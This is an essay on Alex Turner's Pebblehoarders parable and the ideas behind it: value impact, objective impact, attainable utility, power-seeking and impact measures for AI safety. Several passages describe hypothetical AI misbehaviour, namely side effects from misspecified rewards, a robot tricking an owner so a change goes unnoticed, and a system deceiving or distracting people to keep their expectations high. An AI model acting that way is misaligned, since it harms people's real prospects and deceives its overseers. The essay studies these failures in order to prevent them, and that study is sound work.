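# The Pebblehoarders: Alex Turner's Parable of Value Impact and Objective Impact

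## The story and the problem behind it

The Pebblehoarders are fictional robots that care about pebbles. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, invented them for *Value Impact*, an illustrated post published in September 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post comes early in a longer argument about why some events seem like a big deal to people and how to build an AI system that does its job without wrecking everything around it. Turner tells the story in hand-drawn panels, each with a line or two of text, and often stops to set the reader an exercise.

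In Turner's first scene, XYZ is a Pebblehoarder from the planet Pebblia and morally values collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which every Pebblehoarder knows are worthless. In the second scene, people on Earth learn that someone is torturing humans on Iniron, a planet very far away. In the third, an asteroid strikes Earth. Turner gives the reader three minutes to imagine the scenes vividly and compare them, then asks how big a deal each event is from several points of view.

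The obsidian is a curiosity to a human but the end of nearly everything to XYZ, and Turner spends several panels on the robot's grief. Pebblehoarder civilisation might recover, since it is possible to make more pebbles, but if XYZ does not know that, the loss feels complete and the universe feels dead. Turner compares this to the despair people might feel on watching the Earth shatter. Humans feel a pull to help the victims on Iniron, while XYZ does not care because no pebbles are at stake. Turner adds that even if XYZ were on Iniron, it would only wonder how the news affected its own concerns.

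Turner asks how bad the asteroid strike on Earth would be for the reader and for XYZ, first if they are on Earth and then if they are on Pebblia. On Earth, it would be a disaster for both, since XYZ could not hoard pebbles if it were destroyed. On Pebblia, the reader would still feel the loss of Earth, as a human would anywhere, but a Pebblehoarder out of danger would not mind. Turner uses these answers to distinguish value impact, which depends on what an agent cares about, from objective impact, which matters to almost any agent in the affected place.

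One reader commented that the asteroid scene fell flat because it was unclear what the strike did. The reader noted that an asteroid might destroy pebbles or make new ones, and would have immediately grouped humans with any nearby Pebblehoarders if Turner had said that the strike caused a massive catastrophe. The complaint is fair, but Turner could fix the scene by adding a sentence saying that the asteroid threatens to kill whoever is there. His remark about dead hoarders already assumes this.

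### Agents, side effects and impact measures

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a robot or an AI system. Researchers often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected number. XYZ's function might count all the pebble collections in existence, or only the ones XYZ owns. Turner notes that trouble in a distant pebble colony is bad for a Pebblehoarder who cares about every collection, but doesn't matter to one who cares only about its own.

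Engineers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning do something similar. They write a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Problems arise from what the reward function leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the vase has no weight in the reward and even a tiny saving of effort outweighs it. A side effect is damage of this kind, which the task did not call for and the reward does not register.

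The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. But an agent could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every disruption. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because a room may already be the way people want it and a disturbance tends to move it away from that.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes a version of the problem set on a grid. An agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and a box blocks the way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The designers want the agent to take the longer route, but the reward function contains nothing about the box.

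Irreversibility matters because people usually expect to fix a bad reward function after seeing its effects. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagined a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The equipment stays broken even though the designers correct the function immediately.

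An impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an AI system's actions affect anything at all, and it is meant to work without a list of vases to protect. The designer multiplies the score by a weight and subtracts the result from the task reward, which gives the system a reason to prefer plans that get the job done and disturb little else. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes several uses for such a rule. It could hedge against mistakes in a utility function that captures human values only roughly, add protection while people test an AI system they suspect of being dangerous, and keep an early system with a narrow task from reshaping the world at large.

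All of this depends on finding the right score, and the obvious candidates failed. Amodei and colleagues first considered the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state. An agent penalised for that distance would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by people. A better idea is to compare the future under the agent's plan with the future in which the agent stands still, but suddenly stopping may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Both measures also depend on how the programmer represents the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the agent's control over its surroundings, measured by an information-theoretic quantity called empowerment. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for one bit, because the agent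 can only press it or leave it alone.

In both the fan and the button examples, the number fails to match what a person would call a large effect. Turner responded by asking what people are tracking when they call an effect large, and he used the three scenes to explore that question. He deliberately kept vases out of the early posts because he had come to see their popularity as a symptom of framing the problem wrongly. He included himself in this criticism, since his own first post about impact had a vase in its title.

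Researchers are still working on side effects. Like the earlier papers, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from a reward function that its designer may have got wrong. It builds on the method that Turner and his co-authors proposed in 2019.

### Turner and *Reframing Impact*

In early 2018 Turner became convinced that somebody needed to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people want. By his own account he remembered little formal mathematics or computer science, so he started reading textbooks. He also found a new doctoral adviser who would let him work on AI safety. By February 2019 he and his co-authors had a working method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Turner wrote the Pebblehoarders parable later, to explain why a method like this might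 measure the right thing.

The parable belongs to *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence (LessWrong's word for a series of connected posts) that Turner published under the name TurnTrout. It has fifteen posts, arranged as an introduction and three parts, and he estimated that it took about 700 hours over nine months. The three parts cover why people think some things are big deals, why capable AI systems with goals of their own would by default have reason to affect people catastrophically, and how someone might build agents without those reasons. "Value Impact" is the first post of the first part, so the reader thinks about pebbles well before AI systems come up. Turner connects the two in the next post, *Deducing Impact* (2019), where he explains that the aim is to understand why AIs might have a catastrophic impact on humanity, and that the first step is to understand impact. He then repeats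 the three scenes, along with a traffic jam and an exploding sun seen from near and far, and gives the reader fifteen minutes to find one everyday sentence that accounts for all of them.

In the opening post of *Reframing Impact*, Turner described an impact measure as the first proposed safeguard that "maybe actually stops a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things", and does so without assuming anything about the objective. He defended the word "first" by discussing the alternatives. He considered the most plausible one to be the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better plans in a trusted pool instead of insisting on the best one. But somebody has to supply the pool and show that it is safe to draw from, and a larger share of an agent's plans may be catastrophic if the agent is already powerful. Turner also liked corrigibility, the property of accepting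 correction from people, but worried that an agent could act so fast that people lost the ability to correct it. He thought a safeguard should come with its mathematics and should not depend on someone first solving a hard and obscure problem.

Others doubted that research on impact measures would achieve much. In April 2019 Turner had asked LessWrong readers for their *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, quoting Oliver Habryka. When explaining a grant to Turner, Habryka had written that such work was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He stressed that the grant endorsed Turner's way of working, not the research direction. After Turner finished the sequence, Habryka featured its first post on the site and wrote that the series had helped him see alignment from a new perspective, though this praise for the explanation did not resolve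 the doubt about the method.

Turner had tried out the sequence on test readers and asked his friends strange questions, but he allowed that some of his psychological conclusions might hold only for people like him. He did not think this would undermine the project, because its goal was an impact measure, and a finding about all human minds would be a bonus.

### The Pebblesorters

Turner took his pebble-lovers from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose early essays, known as the Sequences, gave LessWrong much of its vocabulary. Yudkowsky published *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* on 10 August 2008. It describes a species, either biological or synthetic, whose one passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The Pebblesorters accept heaps of 23 and 29 but cannot explain what makes a heap correct. An ancient leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, but centuries later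 his descendants decided he was wrong and scattered every such heap, including his original. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, an argument both sides found hard to rebut.

A correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles, though nobody in the story states this rule. Ninety-one is 7 times 13 and 1,957 is 19 times 103, so heaps of those sizes are incorrect.

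Then the Pebblesorters prepare to build self-improving AI. A minority, the Heap Relativists, warn that the machines may settle on different heaps, perhaps heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd. They reason that if Biko had built an AI with a utility function for making as many heaps of 91 as possible, the AI would have seen the mistake once it became clever enough, and rewritten its utility function to favour 101 or 103. Their history appears to support them, since educated civilisations agree about more heaps than ignorant ones did. Their nearest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3, and occasionally 9, which the Pebblesorters consider foolish. They conclude that "smarter minds equal smarter heaps" and carry on throwing algorithms together on big computers.

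A human reader can see the error, having never wanted to make a heap of 101 pebbles. Intelligence helps an agent get what it values, but it wouldn't make a machine value prime heaps or human welfare. In the comments, one reader objected that a superintelligent AI would easily notice that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes. Another replied that nobody doubted the AI would know what its makers wanted, and that the danger was that it might not care. That reply seems right, and it captures most of the story's point.

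Yudkowsky also used the story in his writing on ethics. A one-line summary from the LessWrong wiki, posted when the site's readers later went through his essays again, describes *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* as a parable about a society that does not understand its own values. Yudkowsky himself went on to argue that humans and Pebblesorters do not really disagree, because humans ask what is right while Pebblesorters ask what is "p-right", and each could accept the other's answers without changing what they do. He returned to the image in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. One chapter, quoted by a reader in the *IABIED misc discussion thread*, opens with intelligent aliens who care about the exact number of stones in their nests.

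Yudkowsky wrote against the hope that minds will come to share values as they grow smarter. Turner assumes they won't, and asks which events would still matter to both a human and a pebble-lover. The closest parallel to his asteroid in Yudkowsky's story is the nuclear war, which Yudkowsky plays for comedy but which must have been equally bad for Pebblesorters on both sides of the dispute over 1,957. Turner's Pebblehoarders are also simpler, with no hidden rule to puzzle over, only pebbles to keep. He explained that he made them robots to emphasize how pointless the change from pebbles to obsidian looks to humans. If they had been animals, readers might have felt some sympathy for their grief.

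In the notes to the final post of the sequence, Turner reveals that a friendship runs through the illustrations, between an orange Pebblehoarder and Frank, a robot that fetches things for people in the opening drawings. After the pebbles turn to obsidian, Frank gives the mourning Pebblehoarder his favourite pink marble to use as a makeshift pebble. In gratitude, the Pebblehoarder helps Frank reach things high up.

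## Value impact and objective impact

Turner sums up the three scenes in a diagram with the equation "Impact = value impact + objective impact". He defines value impact as what is important to "agents like you", and objective impact as what is important to "agents in general", whatever their objectives.

The equation is informal. Turner gives no units for the two kinds of impact and no way to measure them separately, so they cannot be added numerically. He uses the equation to classify the reasons an event matters to someone. One reader asked whether a woman in a low-paying job that did a lot of good for her clients was giving up personal impact for objective impact. Turner answered that the two do not trade off. If Mary gets a raise and Bob tells her he likes her, the raise is an objective impact, Bob's news is a value impact, and both are great for Mary.

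### Changing the agent and the place

The asteroid exercise varies the agent's goals and location. Turner gives a verdict for each of four viewpoints, and his definitions let the reader split each verdict into value impact and objective impact.

| Viewpoint | Objective impact | Value impact |
|---|---|---|
| You on Earth | Yes, you die and can do nothing more | Yes, you lose people and places you care about |
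| XYZ on Earth | Yes, a dead robot cannot hoard | None, unless Earth has pebble collections |
| You on Pebblia | None, you are out of danger | Yes, you lose people and places you care about |
| XYZ on Pebblia | None | None, unless Earth has pebble collections |

If they were on Pebblia instead, XYZ would lose nothing and the human would lose less. The human's remaining loss is value impact, because it depends on caring about Earth.

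Turner's reason for including XYZ on Earth works best for a Pebblehoarder that wants a hoard of its own. If the asteroid killed one that cares about every collection in existence, it could no longer add to the total, but the collections on Pebblia and their caretakers would survive. It would still have a reason to avoid the asteroid, but its death might make very little difference to the number of pebble collections. An objective impact therefore need not be equally large for every agent it affects.

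Location matters much less when the pebbles turn to obsidian. Every pebble changes, so XYZ would grieve on Earth as it does at home. A human would not grieve even on Pebblia. Turner thinks a human visitor there would mostly worry about relations between humans and Pebblehoarders.

The torture on Iniron can be a value impact for distant sympathisers, but it is largely an objective impact for the victims, who can hardly pursue any goal while someone is torturing them. It looks like another pure case of value impact because Turner asks only about observers. XYZ could stand on Iniron unconcerned only because the torturers had picked humans.

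In the next post, Turner wrote that impact in general depends on both what you value and your vantage point. If the sun exploded, it would matter to almost any agent on Earth, but for an alien asleep on a distant planet, it would only add one more bright star to the sky.

Turner also asks readers to separate the value impact and objective impact of something that recently happened to them, and uses a promotion as his example. The value impact is that the employee cares about the new position. The objective impact is the extra cash, which "can be used for lots of things". One way to check this is to imagine giving the same promotion to an agent with different goals. XYZ would not care about the job title but could spend the salary on pebbles.

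The check also helps with a case that confused one reader, who imagined choosing between hosting a meetup and going on a long bike ride until a pandemic removed one of the options. The reader supposed that this loss was entirely personal rather than objective. Turner disagreed, arguing that confinement is an objective impact because it interferes with almost any goal, and that being unable to see one's family might add some value impact.

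### What "objective" means

Turner calls an impact "objective" when it does not depend on the agent's goals, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of a fact that holds for everybody. If someone finds $100, the money matters to an agent at that place and time whatever the agent wants, but it doesn't matter elsewhere in the universe. Turner replied "This is exactly it" to a reader who concluded that "objective" described how generally an event matters to agents, not the objective state of the world.

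An objective impact does not have to be a large physical change. A locked door or the loss of one's sight involves a small physical change but would interfere with nearly everything a person might want to do. Jumbling stars that nobody will ever be able to reach would move an immense amount of matter and make no difference to anyone on Earth. Writing as TurnTrout in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner listed the locked door and the loss of sight as counterexamples to his earlier idea that impact is closely related to changes in what objects are. He accepted that something physical has to differ for an event to feel impactful, but many physical differences have no such effect.

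Turner was surprised that anything could be important to agents in general. People who work on AI alignment are used to pessimistic generalisations. For example, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem, and Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters illustrate the claim that no argument would persuade every possible mind. Turner took objective impact as a hint that this outlook was incomplete.

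A commenter gave a plainer explanation, which is that agents with very different goals often need the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. An event that affects them will affect nearly everyone. This seems right, and it explains how an asteroid can matter to both a human and XYZ even if they agree on nothing worth having for its own sake.

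The asteroid would not matter to an agent that considered every outcome equally good. Turner answered that human values are nothing like this, and that people are unlikely to meet or build such an agent because it wouldn't do much. He added that such goals are rare in a technical sense, because a reasonable way of drawing goals at random would seldom produce one. His definition of objective impact allows for this exception because it only requires that an event matter to almost any agent in the affected place.

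The exception is also narrower than it may look, because an agent that wanted Earth destroyed would welcome the asteroid strike but still consider it a very big deal. Odd goals can also make a trivial event matter enormously to an agent. In a later post, Turner imagined an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Tying a shoe would be catastrophic for that agent and leave almost every other agent unaffected, so it is an extreme example of value impact.

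### Cases in between

Turner's definitions do not specify how many agents an event must affect to count as objective. A reader who raised this doubted that there was a robust distinction. Turner took the question to be where to draw the line if an event mattered to 50% of agents, or 10%, or 0.01%, and he declined to draw one. He thought that any natural event would affect either a very low or a very high percentage of agents. To get a percentage in the middle, he had to invent a rule that shuts agents off only if the code for their goal starts with a zero.

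Another reader's example makes this less convincing. Winning a place on a PhD programme at the University of California, Berkeley, had felt like a big deal to this reader. It mattered because it offered a chance to learn more about AI alignment and to spend time with friends in the Bay Area. Neither benefit was automatic, and many people would want neither. The reader did not value being a Berkeley student for its own sake, and although the place came with pay, it was not simply useful to everyone. The reader compared it to a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for GameStop, a chain of video game shops.

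The trouble comes partly from Turner's examples. His definitions depend on how many different goals an event affects, but the promotion example can suggest that value impact concerns ends and objective impact concerns means. In that example, the value part is something the employee cares about and the objective part is a means to other things. The PhD place is a means that serves only some ends, and Turner's definitions can still be applied to it. Elsewhere he described value impact as "narrow" impact, which affects agents with goals very similar to one's own. On that reading, the pay is an objective impact and most of the rest is value impact.

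The voucher is harder to classify. One that works only in a video game shop helps a fairly narrow range of goals, one that works in any shop in town helps many more, and one that works everywhere is nearly cash. Such vouchers are not contrived, and it would be easy to print a series that went from narrow to broad in small steps. Turner is probably right that most striking events are easy to classify, but his claim that natural events fall at the extremes is too strong. It would be safer to treat objectivity as a matter of degree.

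Cash raises a different problem, because its usefulness depends on where the agent is. One commenter accepted that death is relevant to agents in general, but said dollars would be useless on Pebblia if its economy ran on exchanging pebbles for pebbles. Turner first pointed to his remark about how humans on Pebblia would see the loss of the pebbles. The commenter did not see the connection, since that remark was about value impact and the objection was about objective impact. Turner then agreed that the importance of a resource is "highly context-dependent", because it comes from what the resource makes possible later, and said the sequence would return to this.

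That concession fits his definition, which ties an objective impact to a place and time, but it changes the parable. If Pebblia used pebbles as money, a human living there would need them to buy food and shelter, and would be ruined along with everyone else when they turned to obsidian. Turner's main example of value impact would then include a large objective impact. XYZ would lose its savings as well as the thing it valued most. The parable is a clean example of value impact only if pebbles have no other use.

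Turner's definitions separate impacts by how many kinds of agent they affect, and do not rank them by importance. A value impact can be as devastating as any other, as XYZ's grief shows. One commenter summarised objective impact as the idea that surviving and keeping the ability to make one's own decisions is more important than getting the particular things one wants, but the definitions do not imply this.

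### How much the intuitions can prove

Turner warned that his conclusions might not hold for everyone, and mentioned that some people have no mental imagery. In the comments on his *Attainable Utility Theory* (2019), the post that gives his solution to the exercise, he reported that the intuitions had worked for the roughly 20 people who saw the first part of the sequence. That is a small group, and a few readers described quite different reactions.

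One reader imagined the sun exploding and felt no impact, since life would be normal until the moment it ended. The same reader thought a passenger's destination had a big impact on a taxi driver, even if the driver had no preference between addresses. Another reader imagined a planet of aliens whose joy and suffering exactly balanced. Nobody could help the planet, so its destruction would be morally neutral and would change nobody's plans, but it still felt like a big deal to the reader.

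Turner replied that, to him, hearing the address or learning about the planet felt like discovering a fact, which was not the feeling he meant. He said he was using examples to point at a particular feeling and could not easily settle edge cases without access to other people's emotions. This admission is reasonable, but it makes his psychological claim hard to refute, because he can attribute any contrary report to a different feeling.

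The distinction between value impact and objective impact depends less on intuition than Turner's later use of what people find impactful as a guide to what an AI system should avoid. A destroyed robot cannot hoard pebbles, and $100 is useful to people with very different tastes, whether or not a reader feels anything when imagining these cases.

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this approach in the comments on Turner's post. He thought that work on low-impact AI should be grounded in situations where a system might behave in an undesirably high-impact way. Researchers could then look for what those situations had in common, perhaps using some philosophy to separate the important similarities from the accidental ones. He contrasted this with "doing analytic philosophy on what the English word 'impact' means", and asked whether Turner had a reason to prefer the latter or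 had chosen it only for exposition.

Turner said it was mostly exposition. He found people's intuitions about impact surprisingly clear-cut, and thought they led naturally to the conclusion that a low-impact AI should carry out decent plans without having a reason to wreck people's ability to get what they want. If the intuitions had been "garbage and misleading", he would have taken another approach, perhaps one based on test cases. He also worried that people who discuss test cases before they know what they want tend to blend different concerns. For example, they might insist that a low-impact agent should behave in a certain way just because that behavior is generally safer.

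Researchers already had test cases of the kind Filan wanted, and some reveal problems that comparing pebbles with asteroids would not. In one, a robot must paint a car pink, and the owner will naturally notice the new colour and tell people. If the robot loses reward for every difference it makes beyond the task itself, it has a reason to trick the owner into not noticing.

Other cases support Turner's worry. In one, a robot cook is making breakfast for a voter who will decide an election. The voter will back one candidate after eating apricots and the other after eating biscuits, and would prefer biscuits. The researchers who devised the case thought the robot should serve biscuits, because all sorts of minor effects could swing an election that close. Another researcher was less sure, and disliked the idea of a machine influencing a large number of close decisions. They agreed about the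 facts but disagreed about what a low-impact system is supposed to prevent.

Turner also told Filan that he made this choice because he already knew his reasoning led to a compact understanding of the test cases. This weakens the contrast between the two methods, because part of Turner's confidence in the intuitions came from the cases Filan wanted him to start with, even though readers met the pebbles first.

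## Attainable utility as the common explanation

Before giving his solution to the exercise, Turner added one more clue by asking readers to suppose that the sun will explode. He wrote that for people who had grown up expecting the explosion, learning that it would not happen would be a very big deal. Everyone else already expects the sun to keep shining, so the same fact has no impact on them. Impact therefore depends on the difference between an agent's prospects now and the prospects it had before.

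Turner's solution is that people judge how big a deal something is by asking "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" XYZ wants collections of pebbles and, as far as it knows, can no longer have any. Anyone killed by an asteroid can no longer get anything they want. A traffic jam is a big deal to a commuter who is late for work but hardly matters to a driver with nowhere to be.

On this account, value impact and objective impact are the same kind of change but differ in how many goals they affect. The obsidian lowers an agent's ability to achieve a few closely related goals, while the asteroid lowers its ability to achieve nearly any goal.

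The Iniron example shows that "ability" needs a broad reading. Someone on Earth who hears about the torture may have no way to help, and had none before the news either, so what they can do has not changed. But they want people not to suffer, and the best future they can now hope for is worse than the one they had in mind.

### Attainable utility and power

Attainable utility (AU) is Turner's term for how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from its current position. Formally, it is the expected value the agent would get by pursuing that goal as well as possible. If the best available plan is worth 10 and the next best is worth 9, losing the best plan lowers the agent's AU by only 1. Turner noticed something similar in everyday disappointments, where a plan falling through feels terrible until the person thinks of another that is nearly as good.

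People do not always expect to choose the best plan, however. In one of Turner's examples, a sad person has a 90% chance of moping in front of Netflix, worth 1, a 6% chance of texting an ex, worth −500, and a 4% chance of working, worth 10. Working is the best option, but the expected value is −28.7. Turner thought that felt impact depends on what people believe they will actually do, so being told that they "could" work is little comfort. The formal version assumes that the agent chooses optimally, which fits a single-minded robot better than a person in this state.

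Expected behaviour also matters when an event changes what someone wants. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, listed swallowing a pill that makes you think murder is OK as a high-impact event. The pill wouldn't change your money or strength, but it is a big deal by your present values because you would probably stop acting on them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the mathematics, using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function R gives each state s a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's attainable utility for the goal R is the optimal value V(s), the largest expected total of discounted reward it can collect starting from s.

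Power, in Turner's sense, is the ability to achieve goals in general. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety that Daniel Filan hosts, Turner pointed out that the French word *pouvoir* means both "power" and "to be able to". The obvious way to measure power is to average V(s) over a distribution of goals, meaning a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Turner and colleagues adjusted this average in two ways:

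POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just for starting in s, which it cannot control. It then rescales the result because total reward can otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

To illustrate the formula, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a dead end can only stay there, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle permanently in the better of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent can stay where it is but can visit the second state only on alternate steps, the second state adds less power, and the total is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

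Turner calls the attainable utilities of many different goals the AU landscape, and power compresses that landscape into one number. He introduced the landscape with settlers choosing a site, who ask whether the soil is fertile, whether they can reach drinking water and whether there are goods to trade. From each answer they learn how well they could achieve a different goal there. Ore in the hills is of little use to them if their tools cannot extract it. In another drawing, the ocean covers a forest, which makes survival harder for deer and easier for fish. Both want to live, so an event can affect two agents differently even if they share a goal.

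### An illustration with three goals

The table uses invented numbers to show how four events change an agent's attainable utilities. The agent's goal might be hoarding pebbles, promoting human welfare or making red cubes, and each goal starts with an attainable utility of 8. The table uses the plain average, without the adjustments in the formula.

| Event | Pebbles | Human welfare | Red cubes | Average change |
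|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pebbles turn to obsidian | −8 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |
| An asteroid strikes the agent | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| The agent finds money | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The agent spends it on a pebble quarry | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the agent is a Pebblehoarder, the obsidian and the asteroid are equally bad for it, since each lowers its attainable utility by 8. They differ only in the other columns, which show that the asteroid would have been just as bad if the agent had wanted red cubes, while the obsidian would not have mattered.

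Finding the money raises every attainable utility from 8 to 9. Buying the quarry then raises the figure for pebbles to 11 and returns the other two to 8, because the agent can no longer spend the money on them. Economists call this an opportunity cost. Turner gave his readers a similar exercise, in which someone wins the lottery and spends most of the winnings on a majority stake in a logging company, which fails two months later. The win helps with almost any goal, but the purchase makes most of that gain depend on how one company performs.

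The quarry also shows that an average can hide changes. The average change is zero, although all three attainable utilities moved by an average of 1.33 if signs are ignored. A single goal can also move an average. On AXRP, Turner imagined a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend extra time upgrading the ability to include it. The upgrade adds a little power but makes no difference to someone who wants to be anywhere else. Telling whether an impact is objective therefore requires looking at how many goals it affects as well as the average.

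The average depends on which goals it includes and how they are scaled. If pebble-hoarding is one goal in 100 and the obsidian leaves the other 99 untouched, the average change shrinks from −2.67 to −0.08, even though XYZ has still lost 8. Someone who filled the list with different kinds of pebble-hoarding could make the same event look like a catastrophe for everyone. Multiplying all the numbers for one goal by ten would give that goal ten times as much influence on the average.

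Turner and colleagues acknowledged that power depends on the chosen distribution over goals. If the only goal considered is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Filan raised a practical version of this problem on AXRP, using the example of a gas. People care about its temperature and pressure, so goals defined by the position of every molecule seemed a poor way to detect the side effects they would notice. Turner wanted neither kind of goal and preferred goals similar in type to the useful ones, which would probably divide the world into objects.

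This makes objectivity relative to a range of goals, but not arbitrary within that range. The clearest objective impacts hardly depend on how the goals are weighted. Under any weighting of the three goals in the table, the asteroid's average is −8 and the money's is +1. The obsidian's average can be anything from −8 to 0, and the quarry's anything from −1 to +2.

### Why not measure changes in the world?

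Turner thought that earlier work on impact rested on a reasonable but wrong assumption, that impact is mainly about how much the state of the world changes. On that view, breaking a vase is an impact because its particles move, or because the object is no longer a vase.

Jumbling the unreachable stars is a simple counterexample. Kaj Sotala, replying to TurnTrout, gave a version with money. You can reach a pile of cash fifty steps away whether it lies ahead of you or behind you. If the pile is on the moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to what you can buy, because you can't reach it in either place. Moving the money a few metres could matter far more if it ended up behind a locked door.

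Turner suggested that it is funny for Pebblehoarders to care so much about pebbles while humans care so much about suffering. Iniron shows the same problem, because a human and XYZ could agree on the position of every particle there and still disagree completely about whether anything important had happened. A score based only on those positions has to be the same for both. Its designer could weight each change by how much the agent cares about it, but Turner considered that "just the AU theory with extra steps".

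Turner also considered what happens when people change their ontology, their view of what the world is made of. He asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, and predicted that it would feel as impactful as usual. But some people have an ontological crisis, in which a new picture of the world seems to leave no room for what they value. In his drawing, a reader of a physics textbook concludes that love cannot exist because there are only particles. Turner had such a crisis himself two years earlier and remembered being unsure what was a big deal. He thought his theory explained this, because someone who doesn't know whether anything is worth wanting can't tell whether they have become less able to get it.

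This is weaker evidence than the stars or Iniron because it relies on one person's memory, and because a defender of world-state measures could say that someone in a crisis is unsure which parts of the world to count. Sotala also doubted that most crises affect a person's deepest values, which might be feelings such as being safe or loved. One of Sotala's examples came from American law, which traditionally held that landowners controlled everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Once aeroplanes existed, that rule would have made every flight a series of trespasses, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala thought people had revised the concept of ownership to serve the values they already had.

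Ricardo Meneghin defended measuring the world's state, arguing that a useful agent doesn't track every air molecule it pushes aside and that its internal model of the world should closely match human intuitions about what matters. If humans are important enough to the agent's plans that it might need to kill them, they will be a large part of that model, and changes to the model would provide a good impact measure "for free".

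Meneghin is right that nobody has to measure the world particle by particle. But an agent's picture of the world only needs the details that help with its own goals. XYZ would presumably notice a missing pebble long before it noticed a frightened human. It might notice humans who could stop it from hoarding, but would have no reason to track whether they were happy. A picture that gave the right weight to human concerns would already have to reflect what humans want.

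Turner objected to measuring impact by the amount of physical change without asking what the change does to agents, but he accepted that attainable utility (AU) depends on the world. He proved that, in simple worlds with a finite number of states and no chance events, someone who knew the whole AU landscape could work out how the states connect, apart from their labels, and someone who knew the connections could work out the landscape.

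### Objections to the theory

One reader struggled with the claim that nothing can be a big deal unless it affects your ability to get what you want, because it seemed true by definition. Turner replied that "the claim is tautological, after all", but he thought it was worth making because almost all earlier writing on impact had failed to acknowledge that people want an AI system to leave them able to get what they want. He checked this against a blog post about relative reachability, an impact measure based on which states an agent can still reach. The post described a side effect as an unnecessary disruption of the agent's environment. Turner suggested saying instead that a broken vase matters because people cannot easily repair it.

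That is a good defence of the theory as a reminder to researchers. But Turner also presented it as an account of human psychology, and at the end of the sequence he gave a 95% probability that attainable utility describes how people feel impacted. He would have no reason to give a probability for a tautology, so this must be a separate claim that could be false.

The taxi driver example tests this claim, because hearing the address changes the driver's route but not how well the shift can go. The reader who proposed the example accepted that impact concerns how people can get what they want, but objected that asking how *well* they can get it turns impact into a single quantity. The reader thought the phrase "This is my life now" better captures some changes, and it doesn't have to mean that life has become better or worse. Turner agreed that how much someone's plans change is a valid consideration,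 but said it was not his subject.

A new address changes a driver's best plan but not its value, while a pay rise might change the value and leave the plan the same. Turner's measure, which tracks the value, is better suited to detecting harm, since a person can usually put up with a detour that leaves them no worse off. But someone who wanted a cautious AI system to leave people's routines alone would also need a measure of how much their plans change.

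The destruction of the planet whose joy and suffering balanced is harder to explain, because it felt like a big deal without making anyone's prospects better or worse. The reader who invented the example suggested that the feeling of impact is a proxy for changes in what we value and our ability to achieve it, and that a contrived case can trigger the feeling without any such change.

A defender of the theory could also say that hardly anyone is neutral about a vanished civilisation. People might be curious about it, or might not think that one alien's joy makes up for another's pain. That may well be true, but a defender can use this reply only so often. If every unexplained feeling of impact counts as evidence of a hidden want, no example could count against the theory, and it becomes a tautology again.

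In a comment on TurnTrout's post, John Wentworth raised a problem that matters more for AI safety. An agent calculates expected utility from its own model of the world, which may include things that do not exist. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. An AI system that tried to preserve these people's *expected* utility could succeed by keeping them convinced that the ghosts were happy. If it tried to preserve the ghosts' real happiness instead, it is unclear what it would have to do, because there are no ghosts.

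The same problem arises without ghosts. In an example Turner added, a person is about to drive off a cliff and will realise it if they keep thinking. The realisation would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so an AI system with the goal of keeping that estimate high would have a reason to distract them, even though the bad news would be extremely useful to them. A theory of why things *feel* like a big deal has to refer to beliefs, but a safe AI system should protect what people can really do, even if that means letting them find out that their prospects are worse than they thought.

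Turner accepted Wentworth's point and said the mathematics was not good enough to give to an AI system as an explicit objective. He described attainable utility preservation as an attempt to get around this difficulty by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people. An AI system built this way would not actively help people get what they want, but it should not stop them either.

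## From the parable to attainable utility preservation

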